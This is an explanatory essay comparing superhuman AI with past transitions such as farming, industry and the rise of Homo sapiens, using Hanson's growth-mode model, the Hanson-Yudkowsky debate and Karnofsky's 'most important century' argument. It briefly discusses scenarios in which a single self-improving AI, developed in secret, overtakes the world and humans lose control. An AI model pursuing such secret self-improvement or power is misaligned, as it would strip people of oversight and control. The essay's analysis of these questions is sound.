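# Historical precedents for superhuman AI: industrial revolution, new species, ordinary technology or none

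## The question and the main answers to it

People have compared artificial intelligence (AI) to the steam engine, electricity, the internet, the invention of farming and the evolution of humans. Nobody has yet lived alongside superhuman AI, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, so forecasts of its effects have to rely partly on past events. If AI does exceed human ability, which past events are the best guide to how fast and how far the world will change?

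The choice of precedent largely determines the forecast. Someone who picks electricity will probably expect decades of gradual adoption, with people in charge throughout. Someone who picks the appearance of Homo sapiens will expect a much larger break from the past, and may wonder whether AI would leave humans in the position other animals are in now. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) argues that the most urgent disputes about AI policy are at bottom about whether AI is a normal technology.

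### Forecasting from similar cases

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own guess had been as optimistic as the others, recalled that about 40% of those teams had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but the education ministry never used the book.

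The story illustrates four terms that forecasters of AI often use. A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster assigns a new case; here it was teams that had set out to write a curriculum from scratch. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, such as the 40% of teams that failed. Fox took the outside view in his second answer, which he based on the record of similar cases and not on the details of this team. The team members who guessed about two years took the inside view, which is based on the causes and details of the case at hand. They extrapolated from the number of chapters they planned and the time the first two had taken.

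Kahneman himself calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) had already made a better, more general argument for the outside view in *Intuitive Prediction*. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, and a planner who considers them one at a time will dismiss them all. But with ten independent mishaps, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is about 65%. People who plan from the details of their own case therefore tend to be too optimistic, an error Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy. They noted that it often persists even when underestimating hurts the planner. Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually take, without trying to imagine each way this one might go wrong.

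Later experiments supported them. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The average best guess was 33.9 days and the average actual time was 55.5 days, excluding four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by the date they predicted, and fewer than half finished even by the date they had given for the case where everything went as badly as it could. Students who predicted longer times did generally take longer (the correlation was 0.77), so the guesses were informative and were wrong mainly in being too low overall.

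That is roughly why Kahneman and Tversky wanted forecasters to combine the two views. The forecaster starts with the average of the reference class and moves towards the inside-view estimate, going further the more predictable the outcome is. Suppose a publisher expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, novels of its kind average 4,000, and the publisher can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky's rough index of predictability is then 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1), and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. They offered the procedure as a suggestion and said nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

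The first difficulty with AI is choosing a reference class. The same novel belongs with other books by its author, with books on its topic and with hardcover novels in general, and each group has a different average. A broad class supplies many cases, but they may have little in common with the new one. A narrow class is a closer match, but the new case may fall outside the range of cases in it. The problem is worse for AI because there are so few precedents. There have been several general-purpose technologies (technologies such as electricity that find uses across most of the economy and prompt further inventions), only two or three great accelerations in economic growth, and one species that built a technological civilization. Kahneman and Tversky also allowed that some questions are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record to consult, such as the demand for nuclear energy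 in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. Some people put superhuman AI in this category.

Cases that are hard to compare directly can sometimes be compared by measuring a different quantity. The costs of development projects in different industries are hard to compare, but the percentages by which the projects overran their budgets are comparable. Farming, steam power and AI have little in common as inventions, but they can be compared by their effect on the growth of the world's total output. The economist David Roodman (2020) used this approach in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* and described it as a "radically outside view".

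### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. It grew by 3.5% in 2025, and in October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

Small differences in such rates compound, which is easier to see from the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. For a yearly growth rate g, written as a decimal, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years and is a third larger after ten. At 30% a year, it doubles in just over two and a half years and is almost fourteen times its original size after ten. Writers on AI commonly call anything above 30% a year "explosive growth". By Roodman's figures, gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which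 is growth of about 3.7% a year.

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and its doubling time never changes. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose two economies both start with an output of 1 and take 20 years to double for the first time. The first continues to double every 20 years, while each doubling in the second takes half as long as the previous one.

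| Output | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, superexponential | Average yearly growth over that doubling, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 7% |
| 8 | 60 | 35 | 15% |
| 16 | 80 | 37.5 | 32% |
| 32 | 100 | 38.75 | 74% |

Over the first 20 years the two economies have the same average growth, so a statistician with only the start and end figures could not tell them apart. By the fourth doubling, the superexponential economy is growing by more than 30% a year. Its doubling times of 20, 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on add up to 40 years, so on paper its output becomes infinite in year 40.

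In both cases, the growth rate equals s × y^B, where y is output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential because the growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the economy. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, as in the superexponential column, where B equals 1. The usual reason for expecting a positive B is that more people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it.

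Nothing real becomes infinite, but a quantity can follow a superexponential curve for a very long time before leaving it, and the curve alone doesn't show when that will happen. Roodman recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population figures, and it reached infinity on November 13, 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.2% a year in 1964 and was down to 0.9% by 2023, according to Our World in Data.

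Growth can also speed up in steps, staying at one exponential rate for a long time and then moving fairly suddenly to a higher one. The economist Robin Hanson calls each period at a single rate a growth mode.

### The two revolutions

In the agricultural revolution, hunter-gatherers began to grow crops, keep herds and settle in permanent villages. The earliest domestic cereals date from about 12,000 to 11,000 years ago, and people in at least eleven regions of the world domesticated species independently, according to *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small societies get their food. The transition may have been slow. *Human-Plant Coevolution* suggests that people may have tended wild plants for thousands of years before domestic traits appeared, and that those traits may have taken thousands more to become fixed. Archaeologists have long disagreed about the pace, and Brown (2018), in *The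 Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering*, describes the dispute between those who favour a slow, scattered transition and those who favour a quick, local one. Farmers then spread across Europe at about 1.13 kilometres a year, according to *Bayesian estimation of partial population continuity using ancient DNA*. Farming supported far more people and more complex societies, though researchers also associate it with poorer nutrition and more disease, as *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* notes. Our World in Data estimates that world population was around 4 million 12,000 years ago and grew by about 0.04% a year until 1700, doubling roughly every 1,700 years.

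The industrial revolution began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, when manufacturers turned to coal, steam engines and factories. The British phase lasted about eighty years, and industry spread to much of the world over the next two centuries. Before the revolution, most people's incomes barely grew. According to HumanProgress, the economic historian Angus Maddison put average world income at $800 a person in year 1 (in 2011 dollars), about the same a thousand years later, and roughly $1,140 in 1800. That is growth of about 0.02% a year. In the United States, income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman. Over an eighty-year life, the American rate nearly quadruples a person's income, while the earlier world rate raises it by less than 2%. The world's population also grew, from about 1 billion in 1800 to about 8 billion now.

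The early figures are much rougher than the modern ones. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* goes back to year 1, but only its figures from 1990 onward come directly from World Bank data. It extends them backwards using growth rates from Maddison's estimates and a later project that built on them. Researchers have even less data for the millennia before year 1.

### Five answers

Hanson treats farming and industry as the two latest growth modes and asks what the next one would look like. In Roodman's summary, Hanson's 2000 paper projects a mode in which the economy would double in days. In his "most important century" argument, Holden Karnofsky starts from the same long record of growth and concludes that this century could decide humanity's whole future. He sees the likely cause as transformative AI, which means AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural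 or industrial revolution.

Other writers think even those revolutions are too small a comparison. The Second Thoughts blog post *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* argues that AI could match the rise of Homo sapiens to dominance, the only past event to score a full 10 on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". Its author expects this within 50 years but rejects predictions of massive change in the next few years.

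The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view. Their April 2025 essay, which Thompson summarizes, puts AI in the same category as electricity, the car and the internet, all of which changed a great deal without ending human control of anything important. Thompson also describes people who think this is the wrong category. They expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. No earlier technology could do this.

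The five positions overlap, and some people hold more than one of them. The table gives each in its plainest form.

| Position | How fast change comes | How large it is | Whether humans still direct events |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as the next growth mode | A fairly sudden move to a new growth rate, perhaps with output doubling in days | A jump in growth like those that came with farming and industry | The growth record leaves this open |
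| The most important century | Within this century, and quickly once AI can do most research | At least as large as the industrial revolution, with effects that may last as long as civilization does | Undecided; it may depend on what people do before and during the change |
| AI as a second rise of Homo sapiens | Within decades on some accounts, sooner on others | Larger than farming or industry | Perhaps not, since other species lost control of their surroundings to humans |
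| AI as an ordinary technology | Over decades, at the speed of diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use | Comparable with electricity, the car or the internet | Yes, with laws and institutions catching up after some early disorder |
| No precedent fits | History gives no reliable figure; possibly very fast if AI improves itself | Past events set no limit in either direction | History cannot settle it; the answer depends on the AI systems and on how well people control them |

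## AI as the next growth mode after farming and industry

Robin Hanson forecast the next growth mode by measuring how much faster each past mode was than the one before. He estimated that another jump of the same size would make today's economy double every week or two. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to explore whether an even faster mode could follow the industrial one.

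The numbers in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) differ between versions. Hanson finished the first version in September 1998, but the figures below come from his May 2000 revision. A substantially newer version followed in October 2000. In its abstract, Hanson says the record "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

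### Where the numbers come from

Nobody recorded world output before the last two centuries, so any long series has to start from population. Hanson took his series from the economist Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). De Long multiplied existing estimates of world population by estimates of income per head. Maddison had published income figures back to 1820. For earlier dates, De Long estimated income from the rate of population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, population grew about one percentage point a year faster when average income was $1,165 higher, and he assumed the same pattern held in the distant past.

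He also multiplied the growth in income per head since 1800 by an extra factor of four, because he estimated that about three-quarters of spending now goes on things that did not exist then. He called this adjustment somewhat arbitrary and published a second series without it. Hanson used the adjusted series.

For the time before 10,000 BC, De Long had only forty-year-old guesses from a single writer. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates, of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. Only two of his 54 data points cover the first 99% of the period. The later population figures are rough too. McEvedy and Jones, who compiled one widely used set, say they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often," as quoted in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, Roodman's account of his own work on the problem.

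### Fitting the modes

Hanson's simpler model treats world product as a sum of exponentials, each representing an economy growing at its own fixed rate. A fast-growing term can start so small that it makes no visible difference for thousands of years, but once it overtakes the others, it largely determines how fast world product grows. Hanson chose the terms that gave the smallest squared errors in the logarithm of world product, so an error of a factor of two counts equally in 5000 BC and in 1950.

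A model with four terms fitted the historical data with an average error of 1.8%. A hyperbola, a superexponential curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison slightly favors the four-term model, which has far more adjustable parameters. Roodman fits a continuously accelerating curve to much the same history, and other researchers see only one real break in it.

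The doubling times of the four terms were 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. Hunting, farming and industry are easy to spot, but the 58-year term matches no obvious era. Hanson thought it was there only because adding exponentials makes every transition fairly sharp, while the real move to industry was gradual. So he replaced the sum with a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form:

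C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode's contribution to output, y is the new mode's, and a controls how the two combine. If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. If a is very large, the result is close to the larger of x and y, so the economy switches modes almost at once. As a falls towards zero, the switch slows without limit.

The combined economy's growth rate is an average of the two modes' own rates, weighted by x^a and y^a, where x and y are the modes' contributions. Hanson's best fit used an a of 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. When the new mode's contribution is twice the old one's, the new mode has 84% of the weight if a is 2.4, but only 52% if a is 0.094. At the lower value, it would still have only about 66% if its contribution were a thousand times the old one's.

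| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode | CES power (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 (of brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 155 times | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 245 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times | more than 9.2 so far | 0.094 |

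Hanson thought the powers reflected how the economies interacted. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming substituted for hunting and the change was sharp. Industry complemented farming, because better farming freed workers for factories and factory technology made farms more productive.

The last row gives 2020, much later than the usual date for the industrial revolution, because the model dates a new mode to the year its contribution overtakes the old one's. In the model, the world economy of 2000, which was doubling about every 15 years, was still in the middle of a long transition. Hanson therefore doubted that the new mode was industry itself. He looked for something that had been doubling every 6 to 15 years since well before the economy did, and found scientific activity. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when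 world output still took around a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that specialists sharing knowledge through networks were the real source of the growth. On this view, the next mode should also exist as a small, fast-growing part of the economy before it is visible in the totals, which is one reason people now look for such a sector in AI.

The CES version fitted only slightly better than the sum of exponentials, with the same number of free parameters. Its average error was 1.7%, and its total squared error was 8.5% lower. Hanson preferred it, and the forecast depends heavily on that choice.

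### Extrapolating to the next mode

Hanson based his forecast on the assumption that every speed-up is drawn at random from the same distribution, so past speed-ups indicate how large the next could be. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing it by the three past speed-ups gives possible doubling times for the next mode of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. At 2.3 weeks, output would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year. Hanson called the forecast "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

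The precision comes from the choice of model. The same exercise with the sum of exponentials gives next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, an 80-fold range. A four-year doubling time means about 19% a year, which falls short of explosive growth. Two curves that fit the past almost equally well can therefore give very different growth rates for the next mode.

His estimates also varied in the early drafts. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June message announcing an early draft, Hanson (1998) expected the new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In an essay from the same month, which he summarises in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he explained growth by the supply of and demand for investment capital and expected a faster mode in about 150 years.

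Hanson estimated the date of the next transition from the number of doublings in each mode. If the industrial mode ended after as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the transition would have come in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed when the paper was revised in May 2000. If industry instead lasted for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the date would be 2072. Hanson also counted only the doublings of each mode's own term while it dominated, which gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. He concluded that a very dramatic change was likely within a century.

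Hanson then tested the method by fitting the models to data from before 1900 and using them to predict twentieth-century growth. The sum of exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and in his data it grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the transition to industry around 2060. But its estimate of the doubling time after that transition, 6.4 years, was almost exactly the same as the estimate from the full data. He concluded that growth rates can be estimated more reliably than dates.

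This is a better result than most long-range forecasts achieve, but the close match between 35 and 37 depends partly on how much De Long chose to adjust for new goods. Without his adjustment, world product grew less than 19-fold between 1900 and 2000. The test might still succeed on the unadjusted series, because the fits to earlier data would change too.

The quarter of a century since then allows a further check. The CES formula has the two modes contributing equally in 2020, which puts growth that year halfway between their separate rates, at about 5.7%, and it should have risen a little since. The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025. De Long's adjustment added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth in the late twentieth century, and a similar addition would bring the 2025 figure to perhaps 4.2%, compared with the nearly 6% predicted. Either the transition is late, which Hanson's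 own test suggests is the more likely kind of error, or the 6.3-year mode doesn't exist. If it doesn't, the extrapolation should start from the 15 to 20 years that the economy has actually been taking to double.

### Machine intelligence as the driver

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in June 2008 in IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers, gives the popular version of the argument. It presents the pattern as an outside view of the "singularity", which Hanson used to mean any sudden jump to much faster growth. The economy had doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so another jump seemed overdue, or due around 2075 if brains were the better guide. After the jump, growth would be 60 to 250 times faster, and the economy would double in "a week to a month".

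That range doesn't follow from the article's 15-year doubling time. Dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. Starting from the paper's 6.3 years gives roughly one to five and a half weeks, which is close to the published range. The magazine also made Hanson sound surer than he was. It printed that he expected a break more dramatic than farming or industry, but he complained on his blog that his last draft had said only that one "may" follow, and that it might be just as dramatic.

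The growth record alone doesn't identify the cause of the next jump. Hanson settled on machine intelligence by ruling out other candidates. A huge improvement in one small sector does little for the whole economy, and in rich countries farming, mining, energy, transport and construction are each only a few percent of it. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than 10% of American output. But wages took about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human workers would affect nearly every part of the economy.

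Hanson thought the most likely route was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands. Machines had been replacing workers for centuries without such a jump in growth. Hanson argued that this was because earlier machines took over a few tasks at a time and usually made the remaining human tasks more valuable. He expected emulations to be about as good as people at most tasks, so a small further fall in their price would move a huge share of all work to machines at once.

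Growth would then speed up for three reasons, none of which requires machines smarter than humans. Factories can produce machine workers much faster than parents and schools can produce human ones, which by itself could double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing had long fallen faster than the economy grew, and the cost of a worker would now fall with it. A larger computer industry would also improve computers even faster.

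The mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't produce a factor of 60 to 250. The 2000 paper mentions Hanson's formal model of machine intelligence, in which doubling times fall to "a year or so, or even much less". His causal reasoning supports growth of around 100% a year. A doubling time of a week or two depends mainly on assuming that the next jump will resemble the earlier ones.

### Who would gain

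Later in 2008, Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a shared blog. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

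Hanson drew his reasons from the same list of transitions. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, but farming and industry gave their pioneers a much smaller advantage. He thought this was mainly because information had become "leakier". People could see what worked and copy it, and shared standards made copying easier. If the trend continued, the group that started the next mode would have an even smaller advantage.

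Hanson also gave the modern example of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of everyone else, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thought an AI project that tried to improve itself in secret would lack that community. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had never improved the minds of the people working on them, whereas an AI's improvements would improve the mind making them.

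Wide sharing, in Hanson's sense, means that no single project or firm takes everything, but ordinary workers may still do badly. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he expected human labour to stop earning most income. He thought that if machines took over every task, most people could no longer live on their wages. Owners of land and of businesses that build or supply machines would get richer about as fast as the economy grew. He thought a small part of that wealth could keep all humans in comfort, but only if they owned some of it or someone gave it to them.

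### How much three or four cases can show

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Hanson had too few cases, and that they were too unlike one another. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) contrasts the growth modes with experiments in which students predict when they will finish their homework. A forecaster there has well over a hundred similar cases, and the next student resembles the earlier ones about as closely as they resemble each other. For self-improving AI, Hanson had only animal brains, hunters, farmers and industry, so the outside view's success with homework is little reason to trust it here.

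Three speed-ups can establish little, even if Hanson's assumptions are right. If the next speed-up is an independent draw from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any rank in size among the four. Only the middle two ranks fall within the range of the first three, so the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks has at best a 50% chance of being right. Without the brain mode, the range stays the same and the chance falls to one in three.

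There are good reasons to leave the brain mode out. It tracks the largest brain on Earth at each time, which Hanson admitted "isn't directly comparable" with economic output. He built it from two trends: the largest animal's mass doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. If he had used body mass alone, the mode would have lasted about eight doublings instead of 16. Industry had already passed eight doublings by 2000, so the 2072 date would also have been in the past.

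The evidence for a single hunting mode is also thin. Growth from 10,000 people to 4 million is 8.6 doublings, or an average of one about every 230,000 years over two million years. That is roughly the doubling time Hanson found, but the average would be the same if the population had stayed flat for most of the period and then grown rapidly. The geneticists whose estimates he used said only that they "cannot reject exponential growth". In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson concedes that the data on the forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor". He treats a smooth forager era as a prediction of his model that new evidence about the past could test.

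Hanson also has no theory of why the jumps should be alike. In the paper, he suggests that a new mode might need an economy of a certain minimum size or density, or that a bigger economy makes more attempts at finding one. Either idea would explain why a transition comes when the economy reaches a certain scale, but not why it should multiply the growth rate by 150 rather than by 3. In the debate, Yudkowsky asked why the transitions had happened, why they had been similar and whether the same causes still applied. He thought that without answers, nobody should be surprised if the next one were quite different.

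Hanson conceded that there was between a quarter and a half chance that the series would not continue roughly as before, but he defended his method. He argued that whether two things are alike depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hammer resembles a mask to someone decorating a wall, but not to someone packing a toolbox. For questions about growth, he thought the useful comparisons were those that thousands of economists had tested over decades, and that by those standards humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar. Yudkowsky replied that grouping farming with self-improving AI under one word already assumed most of the conclusion.

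Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the particular numbers. Economists have studied growth closely, but no body of research shows that new growth modes bring similar speed-ups, because there have been so few of them. Still, much of Hanson's conclusion holds without those numbers. If an economy that doubles every 20 years made a jump only a tenth as large as the smallest in his table, it would double about every 17 months, growing over 60% a year. Whether there will be another jump at all matters far more than its size, and three past jumps are weak evidence about that.

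A more basic objection is that there may be no series to extrapolate. Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, suspects that people call two transitions "phase shifts" to convince themselves that some law connects them. Ege Erdil, whose forecast Holtz was criticising, replied that nobody is entitled to assume that present growth will continue forever either, and that any forecast needs some model. Hanson similarly says at the end of his paper that accurate predictions of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. That is a good reason not to dismiss his forecast as absurd, but many forecasts that turned out to be wrong also seemed fantastic.

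Hanson later became more doubtful that AI was close. In 2008 he thought machine intelligence would probably appear within a century, and guessed that emulations would take two to six decades. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several. He expected progress to come in many small steps, with plenty of warning. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that the growth record pointed to a new mode within the century, unless something other than AI causes it. The interview predates the current generation of AI systems, whose progress has made such a long timeline hard to defend. More recently he has written on AI risk and, according to his web page, *Robin D. Hanson*, concentrated on the worldwide fall in fertility and on cultural drift, which he sees as its cause.

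## The argument that this is the most important century

Hanson used the long record of growth to forecast how fast the next economy would double. *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's 2021 series of blog posts, uses the same record to argue that people now alive may see the events that determine what happens to intelligent life in this galaxy for billions of years.

Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2021 that the foundation was making very large decisions based on this idea, while the reasoning was scattered across informal conversations and private documents where sceptics could not criticise it. The argument runs roughly as follows.

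1. Every view of humanity's long-run future is strange, and every one of them puts the present at an unusual time.
2. The world economy can't grow at its present rate for another ten thousand years. Growth will have to slow, speed up or collapse.
3. AI that automated science and technology could make growth speed up enormously, in a change larger than the industrial revolution.
4. The civilization that came out of that change could be stable enough to keep the same values for billions of years.
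5. AI of this kind will probably arrive before 2100.

### An unusual time, whatever happens

If humans or their descendants eventually spread across the galaxy, people alive today are among the first tiny fraction of all the intelligent beings who will ever live. If nobody ever leaves the solar system and growth gradually stops, we live during the few centuries of fastest progress there will ever be. Karnofsky adds that it would be odd to rule out a galactic civilization so soon after people built the first computers and spacecraft. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says that on a timeline of the galaxy, we seem to be in "the most important pixel".

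But if the timeline covers ten billion years and is a thousand pixels across, each pixel covers ten million years, or 100,000 centuries. So although Step 1 gives a good reason to think the era is special, it gives almost no reason to pick out this century.

The growth argument narrows things down a bit. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, assumes growth of 2% a year, which is about the recent rate in the richest countries and lower than the rate for the world as a whole. After 8,200 years, output would have multiplied by

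1.02^8200 = 10^(8200 × 0.0086) ≈ 3 × 10^70.

The Milky Way contains about 5 × 10^69 atoms, if we use the highest estimate of its mass that Karnofsky found and treat every atom as hydrogen, the lightest kind. Nobody could get beyond the galaxy in that time without travelling far faster than light, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit in under 250 years.

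Some readers objected that growth measures value, which can increase without using more matter, since people might keep inventing better experiences. Karnofsky replies in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with extremely generous assumptions. He supposes that the best single second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. By his reckoning, 2% growth would reach that total in 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this brings the date forward by only about 116 years.) For 2% growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each of those perfect years would have to become 20 billion times better.

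Karnofsky admits that this doesn't prove endless growth impossible. He argues that the trend is only a couple of centuries old and nobody has given much reason to expect it to last another hundred centuries, so the burden of proof should fall on those who expect it to continue. That seems right, but growth could still fade gradually over the next fifty centuries without anything dramatic happening in this one. Karnofsky concludes only that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time.

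### The duplicator and digital people

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky uses a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* to show how growth might speed up. One person walks in and two identical people walk out, with the same memories and skills. Copies cost something to make, but there is no limit on their number. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could follow up every experiment she has no time for, and some could retrain as physicists.

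The larger effect comes from a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output can support more people. Karnofsky thinks this loop ran for most of history and made growth accelerate. It broke with the demographic transition, when richer parents began to have fewer children. Since then, extra output has made people richer without increasing their number, and growth has stayed roughly constant. The duplicator would restore the loop, because people could use output to create more adults directly.

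Karnofsky gives a numerical example. A hundred people each produce one unit a year, every ten units of output pay for one more copy, and the hundred people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5% a year. If ideas increase in proportion to the number of people, output grows by 15.5% in the first year and 38% in the tenth. In the seventeenth year it grows sevenfold, to about 4,000 times its starting level. The example assumes that ideas never get harder to find. He notes that in reality they may, and then more people bring faster progress only if their numbers grow faster than the difficulty does.

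Nobody is going to build a duplicator, but Karnofsky thinks software could do the same thing. One possibility is digital people, who would be much like Hanson's brain emulations. Someone could copy them, run them faster or slower, reset them to an earlier state, or put them in a virtual world and control everything in it. Karnofsky doubts that consciousness depends on being made of neurons, so he thinks we should care about what happens to digital people.

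The other possibility, which doesn't require simulating anyone, is AI that can do essentially everything people do to advance science and technology. Karnofsky calls it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. He treats the human brain as proof that such a thing can exist, since brains are small, run on food, and learn to do science within a single lifetime. If a program could do the same, its owners could copy it like any other program, and progress that would otherwise take 100,000 years might take ten, or one. Karnofsky describes growth of 100% a year or more, a far bigger jump than the industrial revolution brought.

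Step 4 is that the resulting civilization could be more stable than past societies. Societies usually change because rulers die, children disagree with their parents, and outsiders bring new ideas or armies. Digital people needn't grow old, and whoever ran their virtual world could design it to resist change. Once they had settled many star systems, no single disaster could destroy them. In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky expects that such a civilization could "lock in" its values for billions of years. C. S. Lewis imagined something similar in *The Abolition of Man*, where one dominant age resists every age before it and controls every age after it.

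This step has the least evidence behind it. The economic record contains at least some examples of growth speeding up, but none of a society that stopped changing for good. An argument about what technology might permit can't show that anyone would manage to create such a society, or want to.

Karnofsky also considers, in *A note on historical economic growth*, how much of his case depends on growth having accelerated steadily in the past, as it does in Roodman's curve. His best guess is that the data fit this pattern reasonably well, though he is far from confident. If better data ruled it out, he would give up the extrapolation in which output heads for infinity this century. But he thinks Hanson's growth modes would be a sensible replacement, and they also imply a dramatic acceleration by 2100 or not long after. The theoretical case for the feedback loop would also remain, but with less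 historical support. He expects his conclusions would "still look about right", with somewhat weaker arguments behind them.

That is mostly fair. The calculation about atoms doesn't depend on past acceleration, and the duplicator argument depends mainly on growth theory. Karnofsky's fallback on Hanson is weaker than he suggests, because three past jumps are weak evidence that another is due.

### How much evidence the claim needs

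Many people's first reaction to this argument is that it sounds too wild to believe. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky says he first reacted the same way, and he tries to work out what might justify that reaction. He suggests that a claim sounds too wild when some simple, relevant way of looking at it makes it very unlikely. For example, a founder who says "my startup will be the next Google" has to explain what sets it apart from the vast number of startups that didn't become the next Google. The listener has picked a reference class with a very low base rate and wants evidence strong enough to overcome it.

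The obvious reference class for the most important century is all centuries. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

Karnofsky thinks this class lumps together very different centuries. For most of human existence there were few people and hardly any technological progress, whereas the last 10,000 years have led from the first farms to spacecraft. He finds it reasonable to expect a stable, galaxy-wide civilization to begin sometime in the next 100,000 years. An average century in that period then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one when it begins. This is still far below the 15–30% he wants to defend, so he looks for other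 ways in which this century stands out, such as its rapid growth and how recently people began trying to build AI.

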